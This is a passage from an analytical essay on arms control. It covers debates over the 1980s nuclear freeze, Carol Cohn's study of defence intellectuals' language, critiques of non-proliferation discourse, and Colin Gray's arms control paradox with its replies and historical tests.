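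**Ageing forces.** Critics pointed out that a freeze would stop new American bombers and missiles but leave the Soviet Union free to improve its air defences and its ability to hunt submarines, so American forces might become less able to retaliate each year. Freeze supporters answered that crews can keep aircraft and missiles going almost indefinitely by replacing parts. They expected the last B-52 bombers, delivered in the early 1960s, to serve into the twenty-first century, and the B-52H is still flying. Some reactors would have to keep running under safeguards to supply tritium, a warhead component that decays by half in about 12 years. Warnke thought nothing "outside of science fiction" threatened American submarines, because the Trident I missile's range of 4,000 nautical miles gave them so much ocean to hide in.

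Other critics accepted that the two sides were roughly equal but said a freeze would preserve vulnerable missiles in silos and prohibit safer replacements, such as a small mobile missile with one warhead. Their argument resembles Schelling's earlier point that rivals might need different weapons or even more of them, and it identifies a real drawback of a simple halt. But most of the weapons about to enter production were counterforce weapons. Feiveson and von Hippel counted plans for more than 10,000 new American warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so a freeze would have stopped far more of these than stabilizing weapons.

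**Freezing an imbalance.** In March 1982 Reagan rejected the freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". By Feiveson and von Hippel's estimates, the United States had about 9,400 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,000. The Soviet Union led in accurate land-based warheads, with about four for every American silo, while the United States had 2,100 Minuteman warheads for 1,400 Soviet silos. But the Soviet Union kept two-thirds of its warheads in silos and the United States only a quarter, so the Soviet Union had more to lose from an attack on silos. Garwin asked why anyone would want to balance the two sides' ability to destroy silos, since the side under attack could empty its silos by launching its missiles before the warheads arrived.

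Reagan was wrong to claim that American nuclear forces were generally inferior to Soviet ones. He had a better case in Europe, where about 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles faced no comparable American ones, and a freeze would have preserved that imbalance. Freeze supporters said that Europe's security depended on the overall balance, but this probably did not reassure the West German government, which had asked for American missiles.

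Any freeze suits the side that has just finished a round of building. In 1964 the United States proposed a partial freeze on long-range forces, and the Soviet Union rejected it, saying the freeze would leave it permanently inferior.

Critics argued that a freeze would cost the United States its leverage, since the Soviet Union would have little reason to agree to reductions once the United States stopped building. Warnke replied that leverage came from the ability to build, and that once a country had deployed a weapon, the threat was "no longer of any particular use to a negotiator". He credited Gerard Smith, the SALT I negotiator, with the same view. He added that countries have to stop building weapons before they can reduce them. This is sensible, but it does not explain why a Soviet government content with the frozen levels would agree to reductions. The National Academies list this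 problem among the critics' main worries, and the freeze proposal, which left all reductions to later talks, had no mechanism to deal with it.

### The complaint that the freeze was only arms control

A freeze would have left about 50,000 nuclear weapons in place, along with deterrence and the alliances that relied on it. Like Myrdal's proposals, it was still arms control, and critics on the left could object that Forsberg had merely proposed a stricter version of what she condemned. Her original plan had been broader. Wittner reports that in 1979 she wanted the peace groups to campaign for an end to military intervention abroad as well as for a freeze, and that she dropped the demand about intervention when she addressed their national meeting that December.

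Forsberg's answer was tactical: a movement needed a demand big enough to excite people but realistic enough to persuade them, which could then lead to reductions. By 1988 she had conceded much of the objection. She told WGBH that the campaign had been "a mile wide and an inch deep". It had taught people to fear nuclear weapons without teaching them that NATO relied on those weapons to deter a conventional war in Europe. When politicians explained this and said that modernization had to continue, many activists had no reply and stopped campaigning. Forsberg then turned to cutting conventional forces, which she thought had to come before deep nuclear cuts.

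### Whether the campaign moved Reagan

Wittner believes the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. Evangelista and Crawford say that it was part of a wider movement that pushed the Reagan administration towards negotiation. Forsberg made the boldest claim in 1987, saying that "the nuclear freeze movement" had turned the administration around between 1981 and 1988.

The dates give this some support. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced the freeze resolution on 10 March 1982. Three weeks later Reagan invited the Soviet Union to join in substantial reductions. On 31 May he announced that the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) would open in June, and he promised not to undercut SALT II, a treaty he had campaigned against. The freeze proposal had 74 percent support, so it probably influenced the timing of these moves.

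But Robert Dean of the State Department told the 1982 hearing that modernizing nuclear forces and seeking sound agreements were the two essential elements of one programme to restore the balance. On the administration's account, Reagan always meant to negotiate once he had started to rebuild. The campaign's influence is also difficult to see in the INF Treaty of 1987, which came three years after the movement had faded. Early in a 1988 interview, Forsberg called the treaty largely a product of the popular movements in America and Europe. But later in the interview, asked whether she would credit public pressure, she said "Frankly I wouldn't", and credited Mikhail Gorbachev for accepting an offer that the West had expected him to refuse.

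The campaign had little effect on the weapons. By Forsberg's figures, military spending rose by half between 1981 and 1985, and the MX, the B-1 bomber and the Trident II missile all eventually entered service. Congress found ways to support both the freeze and the weapons. Opponents added amendments to the 1983 House resolution, including one calling for a "vigorous" programme of research and development, until both sides could claim victory. Three weeks after it passed, the House voted for the MX. Forsberg said this "just tore up the freeze movement".

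Meanwhile, some moderate senators proposed a "build-down", under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. The administration put a version of this into its START position. According to Evangelista and Crawford, the administration was happy to accept the small mobile missile that supporters of the build-down wanted, as long as it could have the MX too, and the supporters agreed.

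The campaign probably helped bring about talks, which then took away much of its support. Forsberg noticed that Americans in general became frightened when the superpowers were not talking and calmed down once negotiations began, whatever happened to the weapons. At the end of 1983, the campaign tried to escape this pattern by asking Congress to cut off money for warhead and missile tests as long as the Soviet Union also stopped testing. Members could not vote for both this cutoff and the MX missile, and the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

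## Critical scholars on the language of defence intellectuals

Forsberg complained that the public and the experts meant different things by the same words. While Forsberg was campaigning, Carol Cohn, another American opponent of nuclear weapons, studied how the experts talked among themselves. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she called their vocabulary "technostrategic" because it relied on technological ways of thinking, such as mathematical modelling and game theory. The defence intellectuals were civilians, almost all men, who moved between universities, think tanks and government and developed the theory behind American nuclear policy. Cohn argued that people who learned their language gradually stopped thinking about what nuclear weapons do to human beings.

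### A year at a defence studies centre

In the summer of 1984 Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control, where well-known strategists lectured. She then accepted an offer to stay at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control, which she did not name, and spent a year there as a participant observer. She went to lectures, argued with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She also joined trips to a submarine base, a missile submarine under construction and the headquarters of North American air defence.

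In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Cohn explained that she wanted to understand how "sane men of goodwill" could act in ways that seemed to her irrational and immoral. She liked many of them and thought them unusually decent. She treated her own reactions as part of the data.

This method can show that a way of talking exists and what it is like to learn it, but it is much weaker evidence of how widespread the effects are. Most of the speakers are anonymous, so readers can't check the quotations. Cohn interviewed students at three stages of their training, but the article does not compare their answers. In *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, a set of notes for a university course in Doha, Musgrave calls the study "one person's experience of one sliver of nuclear life" and points out that it covers only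 Americans.

### Euphemism, metaphor and the pleasure of knowing the words

Cohn first noticed how bland the words were. Analysts called the destruction of a city a "countervalue attack" and dead civilians "collateral damage". A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. The analysts laughed at Ronald Reagan for naming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", but they called it a "damage limitation weapon", on the theory that it could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos and so limit retaliation. They also spoke of "surgically clean" strikes against weapons and command centres. Cohn contrasted this phrase with official estimates of the deaths such an attack would cause. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, projected between 2 and 20 million immediate deaths, a Defense Department study 18.3 million, and the government's arms control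 agency 50 million.

She had expected to have to eavesdrop to hear sexual imagery, but lecturers used it openly. One professor explained that the MX was going into the silos of the newest Minuteman missiles because those missiles were "in the nicest hole". Another described India as having lost her virginity by testing a nuclear weapon. On a tour of a submarine, an officer asked the visitors if they wanted to reach through an opening and "pat the missile".

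Some feminists attributed the arms race to "missile envy", anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott's phrase. Cohn found this too simple. She warned that nobody can read a person's motives from imagery that comes from the wider culture, and asked instead how the imagery helped people do their work. Patting a missile suggests possession, but it also makes the missile seem harmless, because people pat dogs and small children. She thought cosy household words had a similar effect. Submariners called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm", and officials called the president's annual plan for building warheads "the shopping list". Musgrave finds these domestic words more significant than the sexual ones, because they make nuclear weapons seem ordinary.

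Then she started to enjoy the acronyms. They were fun to say, and almost everyone she observed liked using them, including doves and women. A submarine-launched cruise missile was a "slick'em". The aircraft from which the president would supposedly direct a nuclear war was "Kneecap", and the joke let people keep discussing an idea that few of them believed in. Fluency also made her feel in control, and nuclear war frightened her less as she took part in more of these conversations.

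For a while she asked her questions in ordinary English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to terms such as "escalation dominance", they answered seriously and at length, but she could no longer say what she wanted to say. The word "peace" marked a speaker as a naive activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to numbers and types of weapons.

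She was most disturbed by the change in her own thinking. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She became excited about a new argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, which was based on the advantages of such a promise for the forces in western Europe. A day or two later, she was appalled that she had needed a military reason. At other times she compared two arms control proposals at length before she noticed that both assumed permanent hostility between the superpowers and aimed to manage the arms race rather than end it. She had known this before she arrived but had effectively forgotten it.

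### Weapons as the point of reference

Cohn did not think blunter words would solve the problem, because analysts who had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would still be reasoning about a model in which weapons are what survive or die. She illustrated this with a passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer in The New Republic in January 1985. He imagined that the United States and the Soviet Union had banned MIRVs, built no missile defences and relied on small, single-warhead missiles. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would use up two missiles for every one it destroyed, and Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed".

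With 1,000 missiles in silos on each side, a first strike under Krauthammer's arrangement compares with one by ten-warhead missiles as follows:

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos destroyed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attacker's remaining missiles | 0 | 800 |
| Other side's remaining missiles | 500 | 0 |
| Warheads exploding in the country attacked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
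| Verdict | Stable | Unstable |

The verdict that the attacker is "worse off" depends on the two rows that count remaining missiles. In the first column, the attacker has none and the other side has 500. The attacker's territory is untouched, while a thousand nuclear weapons have exploded in the other country, each ten to a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Cohn's figures. The statement makes sense only if "aggressor" and "aggressed" refer to two stocks of missiles.

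A strategist would reply that Krauthammer was explaining why nobody would attack. A sensible government will not launch a first strike that would leave it disarmed and facing 500 missiles that can reach its cities, so nobody dies. This is a good answer, because the theory still includes civilian deaths as the threat that deters the attack. For the same reason, Schelling had approved of weapons fit only for punishing civilians.

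The reply does not address Cohn's objection to the word "incentive". In this reasoning, a government has an incentive to start a nuclear war if it would finish with more missiles than its enemy, regardless of its war aims or what happened to its people. Few governments would think 800 spare missiles worth the risk, so the calculation may exaggerate the danger of MIRVs. It also makes a new missile seem to improve safety. Krauthammer's single-warhead missile was the Midgetman, a small missile that moderates in Congress had wanted in exchange for accepting the MX.

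### Whose weapons count as the problem

The workshop discussed countries outside the two alliances only once, in a lecture on the spread of nuclear weapons. The lecturer compared younger countries to children, who could not yet be trusted to know what was good for them and needed parents to set limits. Cohn gave this only a paragraph, but in the 1990s it became a main theme of critical security studies, a school of international relations that studies how governments come to regard some things as threats and who benefits from their definitions.

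Krauthammer also supplied this school with an early text when he wrote in 1991, during the Gulf War, that the spread of weapons of mass destruction would be the greatest threat to world security. He argued that the West should deny such weapons to dangerous states, disarm those that acquired them and build defences against the rest. *Reimagining Security* (Mutimer 1994) showed how closely policy followed these proposals. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991. The western export controls aimed at communist countries ended in March 1994, and the participating states began replacing them with controls aimed at proliferation. That June, NATO announced that it would improve its defences against these weapons if necessary.

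Mutimer argued that the word "proliferation" helped to produce these policies. Biologists use it for the multiplication of cells, often in connection with cancer. Applied to weapons, it suggests something that spreads from a source by itself unless somebody contains it, so the obvious remedy is to restrict the supply of technology. The metaphor hides the role of the governments and companies that sell the technology, and the buyers' reasons for wanting it. The large arsenals of the Middle East, which western governments were now calling "destabilizing", had come mostly from the United States and the Soviet Union.

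Mutimer made a similar case about "stability" and "balance". A balance has two pans, so the metaphor encourages people to describe the Middle East as Arabs against Israelis, or South Asia as India against Pakistan, when more than two parties are involved. It also encourages counting weapons. In the first reports to the UN register of arms transfers, Britain listed 25 tanks sent to Nigeria in the same category as six obsolete ones sent to Swiss museums, and only a voluntary note identified the museum pieces. Once two sides are in balance, any change, even a reduction, looks dangerous. Mutimer noted that Colin Gray had also criticized arms control for neglecting politics, though from very different assumptions.

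Governments could use this vocabulary and still sell plenty of weapons. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he wanted to stop the build-up of "unnecessary and destabilizing" weapons in the Middle East while supporting every state's legitimate need to defend itself. In July the five permanent members of the Security Council, which were major arms exporters, promised not to transfer conventional arms where this would undermine stability. They would decide for themselves which transfers did so.

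Krause and Latham (1998), in *Constructing non-proliferation and arms control*, traced these habits to the Cold War. Western governments had learned from dealing with Moscow to trust nuclear deterrence, parity, expert negotiation and strict verification, and then treated these lessons as universal. Their counter-example was Indian strategic thought, which holds that a clear military advantage can deter as well as a balance can. Krause and Latham also argued that the West sorted countries into trustworthy and untrustworthy owners of the same weapons. Britain, France and the United States said that their own nuclear weapons kept order, but called such weapons a danger in the hands of "rogue states". In Krause and Latham's account, these states were behaving as they always had, and western governments came to see them as a major threat only after losing the Soviet Union as an enemy.

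The last point is too strong for Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in 1990 and, as Mutimer acknowledges, sought nuclear weapons despite having promised not to in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government can reasonably distrust a state that breaks such a promise without believing that the state's people are less civilized. But India had never signed the treaty, so this reasoning does not explain why it should also face controls on technology. Mutimer quotes Prakash Shah, an Indian ambassador, who argued in 1993 that the treaty should become an instrument of disarmament. India, which saw nuclear weapons as the problem no matter who had them, had been saying much the same since Trivedi's speech in 1965.

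These critics attacked the claim that some states may properly own nuclear weapons. Their argument suggests that a government can reduce its arsenal while strengthening its claim to the weapons it keeps. They made it while western arsenals were shrinking fast, so it does not show that arms control increased anyone's stockpile.

In *Reconceptualising Arms Control*, a collection of articles from a journal's special issue, Cooper and Mutimer (2014) wrote that the field of arms control had usually served "various academic, economic and military hegemonies". They mocked its specialists for the thrill they got from "speaking acronyms to power". They compared its literature to science fiction because it was presented as realistic but relied on guesses about future technology and a kind of war that had never happened. They thought the Cold War talks had at least been conversations, if scripted ones,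 whereas powerful states now lectured weaker ones on which weapons they could own. They wanted to drop the term "arms control", as Myrdal had in 1967, but they offered no replacement theory. They reported that one of the conferences behind the collection had split between people who wanted to solve problems and people who wanted to change the whole framework.

The disagreement extends to the UN Arms Trade Treaty, which activists celebrate as a gain for human security and critics describe as an accommodation with militarism (Stavrianakis, 2018, *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*).

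### Whether the words permitted the weapons

Cohn made two claims about policy that are hard to reconcile. Early in her article she wrote that defence intellectuals' language "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy. At the end she called it an "ideological curtain" that hides the actual reasons for decisions, and said that it justifies outcomes reached for other reasons far more often than it shapes decisions. If the second claim is right, removing the language would stop a weapon only where someone whose consent mattered would have refused without it.

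To show that this happened, a historian would first have to find officials who wanted a weapon for one reason and defended it with another. Archives contain evidence that American officials used "stability" in this way. The historian would also have to find legislators or allies whom the official argument persuaded, which is much harder because a senator who votes for a missile and repeats the Pentagon's case for it may really want the jobs.

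The MX is a partial test of whether the language shaped decisions. By the arithmetic in the table, ten accurate warheads in a vulnerable silo are about the worst choice available. Anyone fluent in the language could have made a strong case against putting the MX in Minuteman silos, but the Reagan administration deployed it there anyway. This favours the view that the language was a curtain hiding the real reasons for decisions over the view that it shaped them. The case also shows that the vocabulary can be used to argue against some weapons, and Krauthammer's own scheme would have banned MIRVs altogether.

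People have also used the word "stability" to argue for fewer weapons, although Mutimer thought it gave no support for reductions once a balance existed. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, a paper from the University of Maryland, describes how advocates of arms control after the Cold War presented deep cuts as necessary for strategic stability. It credits this kind of analysis with some inventive proposals and successful ratification campaigns in the past, but concludes that such analysis now hinders more than it helps.

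Mutimer's later book, *The Weapons State* (2000), gives another reason to doubt that words decide policy. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and also controls future production. Mutimer accepts that governments could have reached the same treaty whether they thought of the problem as disarmament or as proliferation. But they had negotiated it for years as a disarmament measure without success. Perhaps describing the problem as proliferation made agreement possible, but the end of the Cold War, which came at the same time, is at least as good an explanation. Mutimer's 1994 paper had left the relationship between metaphors, power and interests for later research, so it had not shown that the metaphors had effects of their own.

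Some strategists apparently knew that their models were unrealistic. Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which they defended the models by saying that "other people" believed in them, though they could not say who. If each analyst uses a concept because he thinks others take it seriously, it can survive even if no one believes in it. That would help to explain why showing that the concept is absurd has so little effect.

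The evidence that the language served as cover is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused governments to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. The question is still open. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, a retrospective on the article for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Larkin (2025) asks how exactly the vocabulary distorts policy and whether it might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

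### What happens to critics who learn the language

Cohn described a dilemma for people who oppose nuclear policy. Nobody with power will listen to them unless they learn the experts' language, but learning it limits what they can say and may lead them to think like the people they are criticizing. They may end up looking for the least destabilizing way to base a missile they had meant to stop. She also doubted that fluency brought much influence, since she thought officials made their decisions for other reasons. She still wanted critics to learn the language and use what they learned to challenge the experts' claim that only they were objective.

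Musgrave thinks Cohn was wrong to blame the language. He argues that people change because they want to belong to a powerful group, and that they adopt its language as a result. A member could speak differently, but "doing so would mean being kicked out of the club". He adds that people who want to abolish nuclear weapons may develop their own jargon for similar reasons. Cohn's evidence fits this explanation fairly well, because the workshop also offered her a large honorarium, luxurious rooms and lunches with prominent political figures. If Musgrave is right, a critic who learns the vocabulary but keeps friends and an income outside the profession should be less likely to give up the criticism. Forsberg mastered the technical detail, then founded her own institute, and she kept her objection.

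Larkin, by contrast, became a scholar of nuclear strategy. She first read Cohn in 2016 as a student at Wellesley, a women's college, and took the article partly as a dare to master the vocabulary and beat the men at it. She now describes herself as inoculated against the language, and admits she felt frustrated when newcomers who recoiled from the jargon dropped out of the conversation. She recognized this as the effect Cohn had warned about. She has also become more sympathetic to policymakers, whom she sees as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology, and she says the vast majority of people in the field want to reduce nuclear dangers.

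Larkin suggests that the profession can absorb criticism without acting on it. Teachers of nuclear politics assign Cohn's article and praise the discussions it provokes, but leading journals publish little work that follows her approach, and Larkin often struggles to justify her own. Larkin still objects, though she is only one person and had read Cohn's warning before she entered the field. She also recalls that the closest she has seen nuclear policy professionals come to a fistfight was during a discussion of the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

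## Colin Gray's paradox and the replies to it

Colin Gray thought that arms control could hardly have any effect between serious enemies, whereas the critics on the left thought it had real effects, most of them bad. Gray, who co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, made his case most fully in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). Its central claim, which he called the arms control paradox, is that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interested they will be in arms control. He thought his sardonic motto, "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", fitted the 1920s and the 1990s equally well.

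### Hostility first, weapons second

Gray started from the premise that states arm because of their political quarrels. Weapons, he wrote in *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms*, a 1993 article in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's journal Orbis, "acquire their significance from politics". He recalled that the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian banned weapons exports to the barbarians in 455, and supposed that the Huns found this inconvenient. He expected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls on missile technology to be no more than a similar inconvenience to governments that wanted the bomb.

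He had applied this idea to the superpowers in a 1982 essay, which his institute reissued in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026). He thought "arms race" was mainly a metaphor, which misled people into looking for a mechanism they could regulate separately from politics. In his view, the rivalry as a whole came from geopolitical and ideological antagonism, while individual Soviet programmes came largely from five-year plans, inertia and bureaucratic politics. Soviet spending eventually followed large shifts in American spending, and Soviet forces adapted their tactics to particular American weapons, but Gray saw little sign that one major programme provoked another. If he was right, cancelling an American missile would not have led Moscow to cancel one of its own.

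The other half of the argument is that a government will not give up weapons it expects to need against an enemy. It will sign an agreement if the limits barely constrain it or if the quarrel has already eased. In *Weapons Don't Make War* (1993), Gray wrote that the antagonism behind the need for arms control is "the very reason why arms control must fail". Dodge (2026) quotes this line in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from Gray's institute. If so, agreements would reflect political relations without improving them.

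### What would refute the paradox

Gray's claim can be read as a definition, a tendency or a statement about causes.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Rivals "need" arms control only while they are too hostile to agree | Nothing, because any agreement shows that the rivals were not hostile enough to count |
| Tendency | The more hostile two rivals are, the fewer serious limits they accept | A long record in which bitter rivals accept serious limits about as often as mild ones |
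| Cause | Hostility determines both how much states arm and whether they agree, and agreements change neither their weapons nor their relations | A treaty that stopped weapons a hostile state wanted, or one that improved relations by itself |

Dodge summarizes Gray's view as saying that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. This wording makes it easy to treat the view as true by definition. When hostile rivals sign a treaty, a defender of Gray can say that they were less hostile than they looked, or that the treaty didn't matter. A fair test has to measure hostility by what the states were doing to each other at the time, and importance by whether the treaty stopped weapons that one of them was building or wanted to build.

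### Battleships but not bombers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships, and a second naval treaty followed in London in 1930. According to Gray's motto, these treaties were a product of a peaceful decade. When Japan and Germany turned to conquest in the 1930s, the limits collapsed just as the other powers most needed them. Dodge reads the period the same way and quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who called armaments "a symptom rather than a cause". She also writes that Japan and Germany soon built well beyond the tonnage the Washington agreements allowed, although Germany was not a party to them.

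The timing supports the tendency, but the treaties did affect what navies built. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as they competed in other weapons, including cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty did not limit. An agreement had also seemed unlikely beforehand, as Costlow (2022) observes in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, another publication from Gray's institute.

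The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see on its own. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one soon. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so limits on either would have required inspectors. The Allies had sent inspectors into Germany after the First World War, and even French officials admitted that this had worked.

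Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Gray could reply that France and Germany, the main rivals on land, were more hostile than the main rivals at sea. The British refusal is harder for him to explain, because Britain wanted to hide its weakness from countries including France, which it had promised to defend.

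### How much an inspector can safely see

Coe and Vaynman turned this observation into a general theory. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other can respond by attacking or by building more weapons. Both would do better with a deal that let them avoid this. For the deal to hold, inspections must make cheating too risky for the state that might arm. But the inspectors must not learn so much about that state's defences that their own government would rather use the information than keep the deal.

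A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. In it, a state gains 6 points if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because a 40 percent chance of gaining 6 then balances a 60 percent chance of losing 4. The inspecting state gets 5 points from keeping the deal. If it attacks or races instead, it gets 1 point plus a bonus for what its inspectors have learned. More thorough inspections raise the bonus, up to 5 points if few military secrets lie near the inspected sites and up to 8 if many do.

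| Chance of detecting cheating | Expected gain from cheating | Inspector's gain from breaking the deal, few secrets nearby | Inspector's gain from breaking the deal, many secrets nearby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 80% | −2 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | −4 | 6 | 9 |

When there are few secrets nearby, any level of inspection between 60 and 80 percent satisfies both states. When there are many, the inspected state is safe only up to 50 percent, and cheating is still worthwhile at that level, so no deal is possible. If satellites alone can detect 60 percent of cheating, the states can agree without inspectors.

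Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections exposed no secrets, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would reveal cheating immediately, and the other state could respond at least as well as if it had never signed. In that case hostility would not prevent an agreement, which directly contradicts Gray.

Coe and Vaynman's own example of Iraq suggests that the contradiction is less complete than it looks. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his life and his regime, with good reason. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. But what inspectors could learn there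 was so dangerous to him largely because Washington wanted to remove him. Hostility thus helps to determine how much harm an inspection can do, a mechanism that Gray had not spelled out for the tendency he described.

The deals in the model also include concessions to the state that promises not to arm, which gets better terms on the issue in dispute. The agreement is therefore partly a political settlement, and Gray would attribute its success to that settlement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly objects that two governments have to be open to a deal in principle before it matters whether they could enforce one, and at present they do not seem to be.

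### Four Soviet-American agreements

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Relations had eased but were not friendly. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to satellites, which had improved enough since the failed freeze proposal of 1964 to let each side count the other's launchers from space. Comparing 1964 with 1972 does not isolate the effect of satellites, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile launchers and had less to lose from a freeze.

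The launcher limits fit Gray's description of an unimportant agreement, since the Soviet Union went on adding warheads under them. The ABM Treaty does not fit it, even by Gray's own account. He wrote in 1982 that the treaty served Soviet military purposes by closing off a competition in advanced technology. If so, it changed which weapons the superpowers built, and was therefore important even if it was a bad agreement for the United States.

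SALT II, the next treaty, is better evidence for Gray. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never approved it. Seven years of agreements and negotiations had not kept relations from getting worse. American domestic politics also contributed to the treaty's failure, since it was in trouble in the Senate before the invasion. Ronald Reagan then stayed broadly within its limits until 1986, through some of the most hostile years of the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that hostile states will not restrain themselves, unless the limits required them to give up little. Forsberg thought that was the case, and Gray would have agreed.

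**The INF Treaty.** Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, the talks broke down in 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted essentially the same offer in 1987. Dodge concludes that the change in political relations under Gorbachev made the treaty possible, and the similarity of the terms is good evidence for this.

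But the terms of inspection had changed much. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose, so each side needed people on the ground. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive plants on those terms. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. American officials eventually proposed continuous access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In Moscow, the political leaders decided that their generals' secrecy served more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

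The Soviet side of this story fits Gray's argument, because a leadership that feared an American attack would probably have listened to its generals. The American side supports Coe and Vaynman, since Washington had to redesign a proposal that it could not itself accept, and better relations alone would not have protected its stealth technology from Soviet inspectors.

The INF Treaty is also the hardest of these agreements to call unimportant. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, many of them nearly new. When Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and Germany was still divided. The treaty lasted about 30 years, until Russia deployed a banned missile and the United States withdrew. Its end is consistent with Gray's argument, but the treaty shows that rivals can give up weapons they value before their rivalry is over, although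 relations between these two were already improving.

The superpowers signed START I in July 1991, the month the Warsaw Pact dissolved and five months before the Soviet Union did. No agreement matches Gray's motto better, and two months later President Bush's unilateral cuts showed that Washington could reduce its arsenal without a treaty. However, a treaty that rivals do not need when they sign it may be useful later. START I remained in force until December 2009, by which time the friendship that produced it had ended. Vladimir Putin had publicly denounced American policy at Munich and Russia had invaded Georgia, but inspectors were still visiting missile bases.

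### Whether agreements can change relations

George Perkovich, in *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls Gray's kind of argument incomplete. He thinks seeking restraint "can help create or reinforce better political relations", and that restraint and relations work together. One of his examples is a secret letter Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him to build missile defences and more offensive weapons, that Soviet leaders would then feel compelled to do the same, and that both countries would spend colossal sums without becoming safer. Perkovich traces the SALT talks to this letter.

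This shows that a government can begin talks before relations are good, but not that the talks improved relations, and the late 1970s suggest that any improvement was fragile. The INF Treaty came just before the great improvement of 1988 to 1991, but Gorbachev was changing so much else that nobody can measure the treaty's share. Perkovich needs to show only that agreements sometimes help, whereas Gray's causal claim requires that the INF Treaty contributed nothing to the trust that followed. Neither Gray nor Dodge establishes this.

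Vaynman has since suggested that states often sign arms control agreements when they become less certain how the other side will behave. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign one. If an upheaval in the rival's domestic politics makes the government less sure, an agreement with strict inspections becomes worth the risk. Friendly states rely on informal understandings, but if something makes them doubt each other, they can write down some rules with light monitoring.

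Vaynman opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel room in September 1987, where Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal meant for American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the INF Treaty possible. She accepts Gray's point about enemies who are certain of each other's bad faith, but she thinks arms control may be both possible and useful in the years when a government doesn't know whether its rival is changing.

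### Gray's followers and a different paradox

Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) takes its title from Gray's subtitle and applies Gray's argument to Russia and China. Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that Russia and China do not share the United States' interest in stability because they want to replace the international order it wants to preserve. He would keep talking to both governments but would not negotiate, because the United States tends to delay or cancel the weapons it is negotiating about.

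Following Gray's claim that arms control works best when it is needed least, Trachtenberg remarks that the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain or France. In 1922, however, it wanted a naval agreement with both. These countries were unlikely to fight each other, but a battleship race would have been expensive, and saving money was one of the aims Schelling and Halperin set for arms control. Gray's argument that arms control is either impossible or unimportant doesn't account for rivals like these.

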